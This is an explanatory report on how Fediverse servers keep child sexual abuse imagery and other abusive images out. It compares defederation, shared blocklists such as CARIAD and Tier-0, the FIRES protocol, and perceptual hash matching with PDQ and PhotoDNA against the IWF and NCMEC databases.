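IFTAS concludes that decentralized moderation works across a network of independently run services.

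The first premise is right about blame but has little bearing on whether moderation works. The fact that supports it, that nobody controls who runs the software, also means that nobody in the network could close this server. The Mastodon non-profit can at most leave a server off its sign-up page for newcomers, which since 2019 has featured only servers that moderate actively. In the second premise, "completely" is slightly too strong, since blocked users can by default still view public posts. But the claim holds for keeping images out, which matters most here.

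IFTAS describes its observatory as monitoring the blocks of selected Mastodon service providers, so the 92.6% is not a share of the Fediverse's roughly 20,000 servers or of its users. The true share of servers is probably lower, because a one-person server whose owner never opens the moderation pages probably blocks nobody. The share of users could be higher if the selected providers include the biggest servers. Without knowing which providers IFTAS selected, it's hard to say more than that most well-run servers had blocked this one. That is still an impressive degree of agreement among administrators who each decided for themselves, and it fits the Swedish blogger's account.

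The fourth premise follows if "out of reach" means out of reach from inside the Fediverse. But a Mastodon server is also a website, so a person with a web browser doesn't need the Fediverse to visit it.

The premises support a claim only about bystanders. Someone with an account on an ordinary server was very unlikely to come across this material, and the server's administrator was very unlikely to be storing it. IFTAS makes a similar point when it refers to keeping "mainstream communities" safe, but its broader conclusion is open to several objections.

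One limit of defederation is that it doesn't take the server offline. If Anders_S is right, this one stayed online for years after most of the network had blocked it, and was still large at the end. People who wanted the material could open accounts there and exchange it until the FBI interrupted them. In fairness to IFTAS, a central platform could not have closed the server either. Instagram can ban a user, but it can't shut down a website that the user then sets up elsewhere, and the two sites seized in October were websites too. The comparison favours central platforms only in that a new Fediverse server can exchange posts with thousands of others from its first day, until their administrators block it one by one, while an ordinary new website starts with no such audience.

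The objection is more serious for the person in the picture. A block removes the copies on one server but leaves the original and every copy elsewhere. It may even make the original harder to deal with, because once most servers have blocked the source, fewer outsiders can see and report what is on it. It is unknown whether this happened in the November case. A child in a known photograph benefits each time a server stops circulating it, but the image is still far from gone when 92.6% of services refuse it.

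The last objection is that a block is too blunt when a large server has one offender. If one of the roughly 39,000 account holders on sfba.social posted an abusive image and another server suspended the whole domain, all the others would permanently lose every follow they had on the blocking server. Mastodon's policy avoids this by reserving defederation for cases where the server itself is the problem. Suspending the account is the better tool for a single offender, though that person can open another account on another server.

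Administrators don't always choose the proportionate tool. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center argues that big companies with trained staff can be selective about what they block, whereas a small administrator who might be liable for a stored image would rather block too much than too little. That choice is understandable for an unpaid volunteer, but much of the harm falls on other people. IFTAS itself warns that overblocking from lists drawn up by others can have discriminatory effects on marginalized communities. These objections don't apply to the blocks on the seized server if IFTAS is right to call its operator "rogue".

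### The four test cases

If server A's moderators delete the known photograph when it is reported, C need only suspend the account that posted it. If they leave it up, C has strong reason to suspend the whole server, and there is no conflict of laws because sharing the photograph is a crime in all four places. An American administrator should report it to NCMEC, preferably before the suspension deletes the stored copy. Suspending server A doesn't block the file itself, so the same photograph can still arrive from any other server.

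Defederation has an advantage over methods that rely on recognizing known files when an image of a child is newly generated. Once C has blocked a server whose users keep posting such images, the block works however many they post and whether or not any database holds them. C's moderators also don't have to decide whether the child exists or whether a jury would find the image obscene, since an administrator can defederate for any reason. But defederation doesn't stop the first image from an unfamiliar server, or one from a server that C has no general complaint about.

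Defederation is least suited to altered photographs of adults. If one person posts such an image from an ordinary server, A, and another server, C, blocks A, everyone on A is cut off from C. If C suspends only the poster's account, the image disappears from C, which helps the woman in the picture considerably if her friends and colleagues use C. The image stays on A until A's moderators act. If she has an account on C herself, the suspension may make it harder for her to see what is still circulating.

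The drawing is different because A's moderators, in Japan, may have no legal reason to act on a report from B, in the UK, so B has to protect itself. B could delete each drawing as it arrives, but it would have to store each one first. It could reject all media from A, which would keep the drawings out and still let people exchange text, but would also block everyone's profile pictures and holiday photos. Or it could suspend A, as Stanford found that European and American servers often did with Japanese ones, but that would cut off many people who have never posted such a drawing.

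C and D may keep their connections to A under their own countries' laws, and B doesn't need their agreement to cut A off. If somebody on C boosts the drawing to a follower on B, B's software detects that the post came from A and doesn't fetch it, so B can stay connected to C.

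## Shared blocklists

In the last section, server C cut off server A after C's own moderators had seen Ana's image. Administrators can't do this for every bad server. The Fediverse has about 20,000 servers, and someone who installs Mastodon starts with no blocks. IFTAS describes new administrators who didn't realize how many servers they would be exchanging posts with, and whose servers soon filled with hate speech, spam and illegal content. A shared blocklist (IFTAS calls it a denylist) is a published list of servers that its maintainer advises others to block. It lets a new administrator benefit from blocks that others have already made.

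### How one server's block reaches others

The simplest way to share a block is to tell people about it. Two Fediverse users created the hashtag #FediBlock to warn others about harassers who moved from server to server, according to Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists* (2025). Each reader still has to look into the warning and act on it. Since early 2023, Mastodon has also let administrators upload a list of domains to block, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023).

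Suppose C's administrator suspends A and lists the block on C's public "About" page. A blocklist maintainer sees that C and enough other servers have suspended A, and adds A's domain to a file. D's administrator downloads the file and uploads it to Mastodon, which warns her which connections the block will cut. When she confirms, D suspends A and deletes everything it has stored from A, including the copy of Ana's image that arrived through Ben's boost. A's own Delete message might never have reached that copy. D removes the image even though nobody there has seen it or knows who Ana is.

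D's administrator has relied on C's moderators to decide that A deserved a block, and on the maintainer to decide whose blocks to count.

### Human review and consensus

IFTAS publishes both main kinds of list. For its Do Not Interact list, human reviewers look at a domain's governance, the content commonly found there, its network activity and where it is hosted, then label it from a shared vocabulary. IFTAS includes a domain only if it believes that connecting to the domain poses a significant risk and that it is extremely unlikely ever to remove the domain from the list.

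IFTAS compiles the CARIAD blocklist by counting which domains are blocked by a selection of large, well-moderated Mastodon servers, which together hold about half of all Mastodon accounts. A source server must have run for at least six months, have blocks of its own and not be on an IFTAS list itself. Each source counts equally, whatever its size. When enough sources block a domain, it becomes eligible, and a person at IFTAS reviews it before it goes on the list. Since July 2026, administrators have been able to choose between files of domains blocked by at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the sources.

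When IFTAS wrote its policy, none of the domains on its sources' blocklists was blocked by every source, and fewer than a tenth were blocked by more than half.

The moderator who goes by Seirdy combines the two methods. The Tier-0 list starts with the blocks on Seirdy's own server and keeps those that also appear on at least 15 of 27 other hand-picked blocklists (Seirdy, 2023, *My Fediverse blocklists*). A domain with ten votes can still be added after further review, and one whose staff approve of CSAM can be added immediately, without a vote.

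Suppose both maintainers used the same 27 sources (in reality each chooses their own) and 14 of them, or 51.9%, blocked server A. A would qualify for CARIAD's 51% file but miss Tier-0 by one vote. It would need 18 votes for the 66% file and 22 for the 80% file. An administrator who imported the 51% file would therefore block A, while one who imported Tier-0 would keep receiving Ana's posts. If one more source blocked A, A could join Tier-0 without having changed at all, provided Seirdy's own server also blocked it.

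Thresholds matter much less for servers whose operators welcome abuse imagery, because a human reviewer can add such a server to the blocklist no matter how few sources have blocked it. The server whose domain the FBI seized in November 2026 would have met every threshold, since 92.6% of the services IFTAS monitors blocked it.

| List | Who decides | Test for inclusion | Way off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
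| Do Not Interact | IFTAS reviewers | Significant risk to servers that connect | Email appeal, though IFTAS expects almost never to remove an entry |
| CARIAD | Large Mastodon servers, then an IFTAS reviewer | 51%, 66% or 80% of sources block it | Email appeal, or enough sources lift their blocks |
| Tier-0 | Seirdy, checked against 27 other lists | On Seirdy's own list and at least 15 others, with exceptions | Persuade Seirdy |

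### What administrators publish about their blocks

The best count of server blocks comes from *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). From about 8,700 Mastodon servers, the researchers selected the 1,807 with at least ten active users, collected any blocklists published on their "About" pages, and categorized the stated reasons by hand. Only 364 servers (20.1%) published a blocklist, and 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, cited by 118 servers, followed by harassment or trolling, cited by 85. CSAM or child abuse ranked fifth, cited by 57 servers, about a third of those that gave reasons. Among servers with at least 1,000 active users, 45.3% published their blocks, compared with 13.9% of the smallest servers.

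More than 57 servers may block others over CSAM, because the method can't distinguish a server that blocks nobody from one that keeps its blocks private. The method may also overstate how many administrators investigated for themselves, since some could have copied the reason along with the block from a shared list. The figures don't show how many domains the 57 servers blocked for this reason, or whether the images were AI-generated.

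Zhang and colleagues also interviewed eleven moderators and one experienced Fediverse writer, from seven countries. Four of the twelve used FediCheck, an IFTAS tool that applied its lists automatically, and one of them said that people running a small server have no time to do this by hand. Another interviewee didn't want to block an entire community because of someone else's moral judgment. A third interviewee thought blocking too much was the safer mistake, because it causes at most a temporary loss of contact and people can complain.

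The researchers interviewed twelve people and found some of them through other interviewees, so the study can't show how common each view is. But the third interviewee underestimates the harm of a mistaken block, because lifting it doesn't restore the follows it cut. People on the blocked server lose follows too, and they have no say in the blocking server's decision.

### What a list of domains leaves out

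Gehl, who runs Fediverse servers and interviewed the people behind several blocklists, identifies three weaknesses that blocklists share with lists in general. A list doesn't include the criteria for getting on it, it has no status between listed and unlisted, and it can keep growing as people copy it.

When blocklists don't state their criteria, it is a serious problem for handling sexual imagery. A listed domain might host photographs of real abuse, AI-generated images, drawings that are legal where the server runs, or pictures of consenting adults that a moderator disliked. Labels help, but an American administrator couldn't determine from even an accurate "CSAM" label whether the images showed real children, which affects how US law treats them.

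Evidence is hard to share too. Seirdy publishes "receipts", archived links that document why a server is on a list, except in cases involving sexual depictions of minors, because such links are legally risky. This is clearly the right policy, but it leaves outsiders with the least evidence for the most serious accusations, and an administrator who checks them could download the material.

A consensus list also extends the effect of its sources' local laws to the servers that import it. According to IFTAS, the servers it observes are a mix of North American, Western European and Southeast Asian services, and one reason they block domains is content that is illegal in their own jurisdictions. A Japanese server that hosts lawful drawings could therefore reach 51% because of European laws. Another Japanese administrator who imported the list would be applying those laws to her own users, probably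 without realizing it.

The maintainers Gehl interviewed address the on-or-off problem by offering several versions of a list, so that administrators can choose how much agreement to require. This helps with false positives but doesn't measure severity, since most large servers might block a long-standing nuisance server while few have heard of a much worse one. Seirdy's other main list, FediNuke, addresses the problem better because it selects the most harmful and notorious servers from Tier-0 and leaves out many bad ones that mostly keep to themselves.

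### Files, FediBlockHole and FIRES

Most lists are available as plain files with one domain per line and a recommended severity. Importing a file copies it only once, so if the maintainer later removes a domain, every server that imported the file keeps blocking it. Seirdy publishes a separate file of retractions because importing Tier-0 again doesn't remove old entries.

FediBlockHole is a free program that collects blocklists from sources the administrator trusts, merges them and sends the result to one or more servers. Where sources disagree, the administrator can choose a rule that favours the milder action, which lets a source's retraction take effect. The program also accepts lists of domains never to block, and its documentation suggests including the administrator's own domain to avoid defederating from it by accident.

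Emelia Smith, a developer who has written moderation features for Mastodon, designed FIRES, a newer protocol for sharing moderation advice. She explains in an interview with APC, an internet rights organization, that a FIRES server logs each addition and removal, so another server can request everything newer than the last record it received. A removal therefore spreads as easily as a block. Each entry names a domain, a policy ("drop", "reject", "filter" or "accept") and optional labels giving the reason. An administrator could accept the entries about illegal content and ignore those about spam. FediMod's *FIRES* describes all of this as advice, with moderators making the final decision.

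FIRES came into wider use in 2026. That spring, the list maintainer Oliphant, posting as oli, announced in *FIRES allows for advisories against Fediverse actors, as well* that his service Pelago was converting existing blocklists, including IFTAS's, into FIRES feeds. According to *Trunk Tidbits April 2026*, Mastodon's developers were building blocklist synchronization into the software, with some of the advanced features based on Smith's work.

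On 30 July 2026 IFTAS announced that it was closing the web service that administrators had used to get CARIAD, and told them to stop using it immediately because it was broken. IFTAS now offers the three CARIAD files, Do Not Interact, a list of abandoned and unmanaged servers, and an "Omnibus" file that combines Do Not Interact and the abandoned and unmanaged servers with the 51% tier. A later IFTAS notice added links to Pelago's FIRES feeds and set 30 September as the end date for the old CARIAD file. Automated jobs that still use that file have probably stopped receiving new blocks and corrections, and their owners may not have noticed.

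### Threads, new domains, mistakes and single offenders

In June 2026 CARIAD included Threads, Meta's social network, because so many large servers blocked it, and IFTAS counts blocks regardless of the reasons for them. Opposition to Meta is common. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 40 of the 169 servers that gave reasons named Facebook or Meta. IFTAS advised administrators who wanted to stay connected to Threads to allow it explicitly before importing the list. An administrator who imported CARIAD to keep out abuse imagery but missed this advice would also have cut her users off from a very large network.

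Shared blocklists lag behind new servers. One of Gehl's interviewees described setting up a server for harassment in about 20 minutes, and a new domain isn't on any list. Human reviewers can add it once someone reports it, but a consensus list has to wait until most of its sources have listed it. The delay matters a great deal for newly generated images, which hash databases won't recognize either. Maintainers can sometimes shorten the delay by tracking server operators. For example, if a listed server moves to a new domain with the same staff and no visible attempt to reform, Seirdy blocks the new domain too.

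IFTAS wrote in July that a rapid increase in new domains had greatly added to volunteers' work. It is developing reputation signals to help administrators assess unfamiliar servers, and it wants the network to move towards "consent-based federation", in which administrators and users control whom they connect to. That sounds much closer to an allowlist than a blocklist. The Nexus of Privacy suggests the gentler change of accepting new servers in "limited" mode at first. This would reduce harassment but do little about illegal images, since a limited server's files still arrive.

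Shared blocklists sometimes include servers that don't belong on them. In 2023 Oliphant published a very broad list with little manual checking. One of its sources was a one-person server whose owner had blocked other servers because they discussed sex and romance. Those blocks were reasonable for a personal server, but not for a list that strangers could import. The operator of one listed server objected that the list put sex-positive queer communities at risk, and Oliphant withdrew it. Seirdy, who had encouraged the use of that source, publicly accepted much of the blame. Seirdy's Tier-0 list had used the same source without this problem, because one server's vote counts for little among its many sources and a domain is listed only if Seirdy's own server also blocks it.

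People wrongly added to a blocklist can lose income. The Nexus of Privacy describes a Twitter blocklist that included many trans people who had done nothing wrong. One user wrote in 2018 that independent artists on the list lost all their income.

A listed server's administrator can appeal to IFTAS for free by writing in English, from an address at the listed domain, with evidence that the problem has been fixed. IFTAS usually deals with CARIAD appeals within three business days, but the administrator first has to find out about the listing. A successful appeal has no effect on servers that imported the list as a file and never updated it. Oliphant told Gehl that on his tiered lists, which also count votes, a server can improve its position by making amends with just one of the servers blocking it, but that this rarely happens.

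The hardest case for any of these lists is a single abusive user on a well-run server, such as a man who posts an altered sexual photograph of a woman he knows. Seirdy won't list a server for one user's act unless its staff seem to endorse it, and a moderator in Zhang and colleagues' study would likewise suspend the user and not block the server. This spares everyone else on the server, but a shared blocklist then doesn't help the woman in the photograph unless the server's staff refuse to act.

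FIRES could help here because it also allows advisories about individual accounts. If C's moderators suspended the man and published an advisory, B and D could suspend him too, which would delete their copies of the picture without anyone there having to find it. However, a public advisory would also direct curious people to the picture. Limited software support is a more immediate obstacle. In the spring of 2026, NodeBB, a forum program that connects to the Fediverse, could use imported blocklists only to suspend whole domains.

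### Do default lists create a central authority?

Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote the ActivityPub standard, argued in 2022 that moderating the Fediverse through blocklists and allowlists "always converges on centralization". The Nexus of Privacy illustrates the worry with a hypothetical in which every server has to use one of a few lists approved by a central body, whose members could then decide which communities the rest of the network can reach. The usual precedent is email, where anyone can run a server but a handful of providers now have more than 90% of the market, partly because of blocklists.

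Consensus lists can also reinforce themselves. Suppose nine of 27 sources have investigated a server and blocked it. Six others block it automatically because they subscribe to a list that includes it. The server now has the 15 blocks that Tier-0 requires, although only nine sources have investigated it. Once it is on Tier-0, more administrators block it. Seirdy calls this a "self-fulfilling point of no return" and limits it by listing only domains that Seirdy's own server blocks, so a wrongly listed server has to persuade only Seirdy to remove it. Seirdy also raised the threshold to 15 because some sources' lists were too similar to Tier-0 or to each other. IFTAS accepts that its sources could copy CARIAD until some domains reach 100% agreement, and says that it will monitor this and act as needed.

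Maintainers reply that nobody has to use their lists. Jaz-Michael King, who founded IFTAS, told Gehl: "if you do not like what we're doing, do not use it". He doubts that IFTAS has as much influence as people fear and says it supports having many sources of advice. Ro, who created The Bad Space blocklist, also stresses that using it is optional, and Oliphant tells administrators that they are responsible for every block on their servers, however it got there. The Nexus of Privacy says that lists can also spread power out. Mastodon signs newcomers up to its own largest server by default, partly because a randomly chosen server might not block known abusers, and a good starter list would make small servers safer for beginners.

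This is a good answer to the charge that maintainers can force anyone to block a server, because any administrator can overrule them. It is less convincing when a list is on by default. In the 2026 FIRES discussion, a NodeBB developer said that the software now uses two IFTAS lists by default, Do Not Interact and the list of abandoned servers. If Mastodon's built-in synchronization also had a list selected by default, most of the Fediverse's users could be on servers with the same starting blocks. An administrator with no time to review a list is unlikely to have time to change a default. In practice, IFTAS's reviewers would be deciding for her, even though she could reverse any decision. Nobody seems to have measured how many servers are already in this position, and doing so would be difficult while four out of five servers publish no blocks.

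A default block on servers that welcome CSAM seems worth the risk. Nearly every administrator would block them after looking, and the default spares volunteers from having to look. The argument doesn't extend to CARIAD, which might block Threads, and NodeBB sensibly left it out. IFTAS's Do Not Interact list is a stronger candidate for a default but is harder to check. Zhang and colleagues found that IFTAS didn't disclose how it reached its decisions on the list, from which it expects almost never to remove anyone.

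## Hash databases: finding copies of known images

Hash matching can detect known abusive images posted by a single account on an otherwise well-run server. Shared blocklists do little about such accounts because they list whole servers. A program computes each image's hash and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have already judged abusive. If it finds a match, the server can stop the image, whoever posted it and whichever server it came from.

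### Exact copies and similar copies

A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, converts the exact bytes of a file into a string of fixed length. Changing one pixel changes the whole string, so IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* counts the altered file as a different image. A cryptographic match is therefore almost certain to be right, but it finds only identical files. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers working with the Australian Federal Police, notes that the services people use to share images often alter them slightly. This can prevent a cryptographic match even when an offender has not deliberately changed the file.

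A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so similar images have similar hashes. According to *Perceptual hashing technology*, a guide from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, one family of methods divides the picture into blocks and records features of each, such as brightness or edges. Microsoft's PhotoDNA belongs to this family. The other family, which includes PDQ, describes the light and dark areas as a set of waves. Facebook released PDQ as open-source software in 2019.

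PhotoDNA is the usual tool for finding CSAM. In a survey for the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 responding companies used it and 13 used PDQ. Like PDQ, PhotoDNA is free, but users have to sign a licence, and Dalins and colleagues describe it as largely limited to organizations that deal directly with child abuse material. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) left it out of their comparison in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* because they couldn't readily get it. Most public evidence therefore concerns PDQ.

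A PhotoDNA hash can't be compared with a PDQ hash, even if both come from the same image, so a database has to hold a hash for each method its users run. The same problem with video led NCMEC, Meta, Google and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn to work with the Tech Coalition on adding hash types to NCMEC's database. By the end of 2025 they had processed more than 784,000 videos.

### A worked example with PDQ

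Documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in the Go language, lists the steps for one version of PDQ. The program shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to grey, blurs it, and shrinks it to 64 by 64. A mathematical transform turns this small picture into 256 numbers that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. The program then finds the median of those numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for the rest, producing a 256-bit hash.

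To compare two hashes, the program counts the positions in which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The short strings 10110010 and 10100011 differ in the fourth and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, gives a real example with PDQ:

| Compared with the original image | Differing bits (of 256) | Match at 31? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed copy | 2 | Yes |
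| Copy reduced in size | 10 | Yes |
| Two other slightly altered copies | 14 and 18 | Yes |
| A different picture | 120 | No |

PDQ's instructions, quoted in the Go documentation, recommend treating two images as a match if their distance is 31 or less. Dalins and colleagues give the figure as 30. The difference rarely matters, because an image with enough detail normally produces a hash with 128 ones and 128 zeros, and the distance between two such hashes is always even, so it can't be 31.

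The threshold leaves a wide margin against coincidence. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of different photographs. The PDQ hashes differed in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, almost exactly what 256 coin tosses would produce. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated images would come within 31 bits of each other less than once in a trillion trillion trillion comparisons. Yet the closest pair was only 10 bits apart. The researchers had removed exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, so these were probably two very similar pictures. At 31 bits, false matches are therefore more likely to come from images that look alike than from chance.

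Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless images. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reports that a threshold of about 83 bits wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images in a test. At that rate, a server receiving 10,000 harmless images a day would flag 100 of them, and a volunteer might have to look at them all.

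*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that larger databases also produce more false matches, because every stored hash is another chance of one. If each bit were like an independent, fair coin flip, the hashes of two unrelated images would come within 83 bits of each other about once in 100 million comparisons. At that rate, checking each image against 3.2 million hashes, the size of IWF's collection, would wrongly flag about 3% of harmless images.

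Lowering the threshold reduces false matches but misses more altered copies. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten Australian investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% of the new hashes stayed within 30 bits of the original hash. PDQ did worse with heavier alterations, and no sensible threshold catches every copy. A failed match therefore doesn't prove that an image is new or harmless.

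Computing power is not much of an obstacle for a small server. On a laptop, PDQ processed most files in around 0.08 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 images would take less than 15 minutes. A volunteer can install PDQ for free, but it can't identify known abuse images without a database of their hashes.

### How an image gets into a database

IWF finds images through its analysts and through police intelligence. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, an assessor looks at every image, grades its severity and records other details, and a separate team checks the assessments for accuracy and consistency. Once the assessor classifies an image as criminal, IWF's software automatically creates a hash. IWF then adds the hash to its Hash List, which it updates daily and shares with companies and police.

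Compiling a hash list takes a lot of human work. IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025 and added 317,101 new ones to its list, nearly 870 a day. Some images are hard to classify, for example when a teenager's age is unclear. IWF exchanges data with the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database, which can settle such cases because it has information on victims police have identified.

Hash lists need careful checking because a mistake reaches every service that uses the list. A wrongly listed family photograph could lead to blocked posts and police reports on many platforms without a moderator reviewing it again. NCMEC's repeated checks address this risk. Companies can move faster with their own lists, and 18 Tech Coalition members kept internal hash or keyword lists in 2025. Volunteer servers could also keep their own lists, but sharing those hashes would spread one moderator's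 mistakes to other servers, as a careless blocklist does.

### Who can use the databases

The three best-known databases belong to NCMEC in the United States, IWF in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The Canadian Centre runs Project Arachnid, which searches the web for abuse images. Adding up the databases' sizes would be misleading, since the same image can be in more than one.

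Some databases supply a list of hashes, and the company runs the comparison on its own machines. Others offer a lookup service. A server submits a file or its hash, and the service reports whether it matches a known image. A lookup is easier for a small server because it doesn't have to store and protect a sensitive list, but the server depends on an outside service and has to send it every image or its hash.

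| Database and route | What a server receives | Use in 2025 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's hash lists | Hashes, more than 12.1 million in all | 78 companies | Agreement with NCMEC, and use only against child sexual exploitation |
| IWF's Hash List | The hashes, updated daily | 54 members | Membership, a licence and a mandatory audit |
| IWF's Image Intercept | Results of checks against IWF's hashes | More than 12.5 million files checked | IWF reviews each application; free up to 1 million checks a month |
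| Canadian Centre's Shield | A classification for each file checked | 8 Tech Coalition members matched against Project Arachnid's data | Access through the Canadian Centre |

According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the organization has more than 200 members, so only about a quarter subscribed to the Hash List. Under IWF's *Hash List Global Deployment Audit*, companies that license the list have to report how they store it, where in their products they use it and in which countries. A person who runs a server for 48 active users in the evenings doesn't have the lawyers and engineers that a large company can assign to this reporting.

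Each new user also means more work for the organizations that run the databases. If every server applied, IWF would have to vet about 20,000 administrators, many of them known only by a username. IFTAS wrote that child-safety bodies were "not open to working with thousands" of ActivityPub service providers. It also described detection tools as costly, hard to install and a source of extra regulatory duties.

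Vetting is justified because an offender can open a Mastodon server as easily as anyone else, and would then receive any list given to every administrator. A leaked list could also harm victims again. Facebook's announcement of PDQ, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), presents hashes as a way to compare files even without the original image, but Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research that reconstructed recognizable images from several kinds of perceptual hash. These risks are a reason to prefer lookup services to public lists, but they don't justify denying volunteers access to lookups as well.

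IWF has taken some steps to accommodate smaller platforms. In December 2024 it began a pilot with the security company Cyacomb for platforms that, according to IWF's *New pilot shows way for smaller platforms to play big part* (2024), may not have the infrastructure or capacity to handle hash lists. Image Intercept followed in 2025, with funding from the UK's Home Office. The terms in IWF's *Image Intercept* restrict it to platforms that host users' content or images, and allow them to use it only to detect, block and remove known CSAM.

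The free allowance is about 33,000 checks a day. The number of checks a Mastodon server needs depends mostly on whom its users follow, because the server has to check every remote image it downloads as well as local uploads. A small server would probably stay within the limit, but a large one might exceed it even if its own users posted little.

It's uncertain how well Image Intercept fits the Fediverse. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) encouraged administrators, especially those with British users, to register their interest. IFTAS was still investigating whether the tool worked with Mastodon, Pixelfed and similar programs, how hard it was to install, and whether its handling of data met the privacy standards of volunteer-run servers. Alternatively, one service could do the matching for many small servers, but this raises other problems.

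Early figures suggest that Image Intercept rarely flags files wrongly. By the end of 2025 it had found more than 16,000 matches in 12.5 million files, or about one in 780, according to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. Even if every match had been false, which is very unlikely, the false-match rate would have been far below the 1% in the 83-bit test. The figures can't show how many known images the tool missed.

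### A match on a small server

Suppose Ana posts the known photograph on server A. C is a small American server with access to a database, and one of its users follows Ana. C downloads the image and computes its hash, which is 10 bits from a hash on the list. C then has four things to do, preferably in this order:

1. Block the image. C's software should hide it before any user sees it, and keep it out of the content delivery network, where a copy could outlast deletion.
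2. Preserve the evidence. C should move the file to storage that only the administrator can open and record the post's address, the account name and the time. US law requires a provider that reports CSAM to keep the reported material for a year, and an automatic clean-up of remote media could delete it within days.
3. Report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The report should include the file and its hash, so that NCMEC can catch a mistaken match, as it couldn't with Amazon's reports.
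4. Tell the moderator, with a clear warning. IFTAS's suggestions for limiting harm to moderators include blurring images or showing them in monochrome.

The moderator can then suspend Ana's account on C. C can also report the image to A's moderators, but it should report to NCMEC first in case A's moderators side with Ana. C can give NCMEC fairly little information about Ana because it has only what A sent it. Her email address and login records are on A, where she signed up.

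Whether the moderator needs to look at the picture depends on the kind of match. A cryptographic match leaves practically no doubt, but a perceptual match near the threshold might be wrong, and a false report could put an innocent person under investigation. Cole argues that moderation systems should use perceptual hashes as a guide, not as an absolute indicator. Similarly, in a different context, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that such matching can't give high-confidence proof of where a file came from, but is useful when a person examines the case. On a server with one moderator, that moderator may have to look at the image. Hash matching doesn't end this exposure, but it reduces it considerably because staff on many services no longer have to review the same picture.

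### The same match on every server

C's match protects only C. B and D store their own copies, and ActivityPub has no standard message for telling other servers that a file has matched a database. If B and D have access to a database, each has to compute the hash, find the match, preserve a copy and file a report itself. If D has no access, its copy stays up until a user complains or D's moderator finds it some other way.

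Most of this work would be unnecessary if servers checked uploads before publishing them. If A did this, the photograph would never reach B, C or D through Ana's post. But a server that welcomes such images is the least likely to check for them, so the other servers have to match incoming files themselves, even though thousands of them may check the same holiday photograph.

Checking a file once isn't enough, because the lists change daily. An image might arrive on Monday, match nothing, and be added to a database on Friday. Unless the server checks its stored files again, it will keep the image. Mastodon keeps remote media indefinitely by default, so a server that never rescans could hold many files that were added to a list after they arrived. Clearing old remote media reduces this backlog, and any file the server downloads again can be checked against the current lists.

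### The four test cases

Hash matching works best on the known photograph. Any server with access to a database that lists the photograph can recognize an identical copy, or a slightly altered one if the server uses perceptual hashes, without knowing anything about Ana or her server. If somebody on B saves the photograph and posts it from a new account, C can still catch the copy, which a domain block on A would miss.

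The CSAM databases can't identify the altered photograph of an adult, because they contain images of children. The woman's original holiday photograph isn't in them either, and shouldn't be, since it is an ordinary picture that her friends may still want to share. Adults can submit hashes of their own intimate images to a separate service, StopNCII.

Whether a drawing is covered depends on the list and the country. IWF keeps a separate list for cartoon-style images, whether or not AI made them. That list contained 465 web addresses at the end of 2025. It can help a company block a page but can't identify a file that reaches server B by another route. IWF also has hashes of such images, and its total of 3.2 million hashes includes 8,988 items of prohibited imagery.

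An ordinary check may not cover drawings. When the social network Bluesky joined IWF, it was particularly concerned about cartoons and was taking steps to get hashes of them, according to IWF's *New partnership strengthens Bluesky’s ability to tackle child sexual abuse imagery* (2025). B, in Britain, has reason to want the same hashes, but A, in Japan, may not. Matching may also be less reliable on drawings. McKeown and Buchanan tested photographs and warn that hashing methods have particular weaknesses that could matter more for other material, such as animated images.

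The generated image matches nothing in the database on the day Ana posts it. No analyst has seen it, so the nearest hash will probably be far outside the threshold, as it would be for an innocent picture. Ramachandran (2026) states in *CaseLinker* that PhotoDNA and similar tools "cannot detect new, previously unhashed material". With no match, C stores the image and shows it to Ana's followers.

Suppose a user on B reports the image the next morning, and B's moderator deletes B's copy and sends the web address to IWF. An assessor judges that the image is realistic enough to count as a photograph under UK law and classifies it as criminal. IWF hashes the image, marks the record as AI-generated and adds it to the Hash List. From then on, the image is as easy to find as the known photograph. If C rescans its storage, it will find the copy it accepted the day before, and if somebody posts the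 image again a year later, C can block it on arrival.

The match doesn't tell C whether the image is illegal in the United States, but C can remove it anyway.

However, this protects C only against copies of that image. If Ana generates another picture, even one of the same invented child, its hash will usually be different. Somebody will have to find and assess each new image, while a model can produce more in seconds. During the hours or days before a hash exists, C has to rely on user reports, blocks against the account or server, or a classifier, a model that estimates whether an image it has never seen before is abusive.

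## Finding newly generated images that no database holds

When C's hash check finds nothing, as with Ana's generated image, C can still run a classifier on the picture and use other tools to look for signs that AI made it. The account that posted it, the links that account shares and any reports about it may also give C a reason to look closer. None of this is as reliable as a hash match, and a person has to check the results.

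### Abusive and synthetic are separate questions

Most laws and server rules depend much more on whether an image is abusive than on whether AI made it. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, note that the law of England and Wales on intimate images of adults applies equally to real and synthetic ones. US law on child imagery does depend partly on whether the child is real, but AI-detection software can't determine that, because it may give the same result for an invented child as for an altered photograph of a real one.

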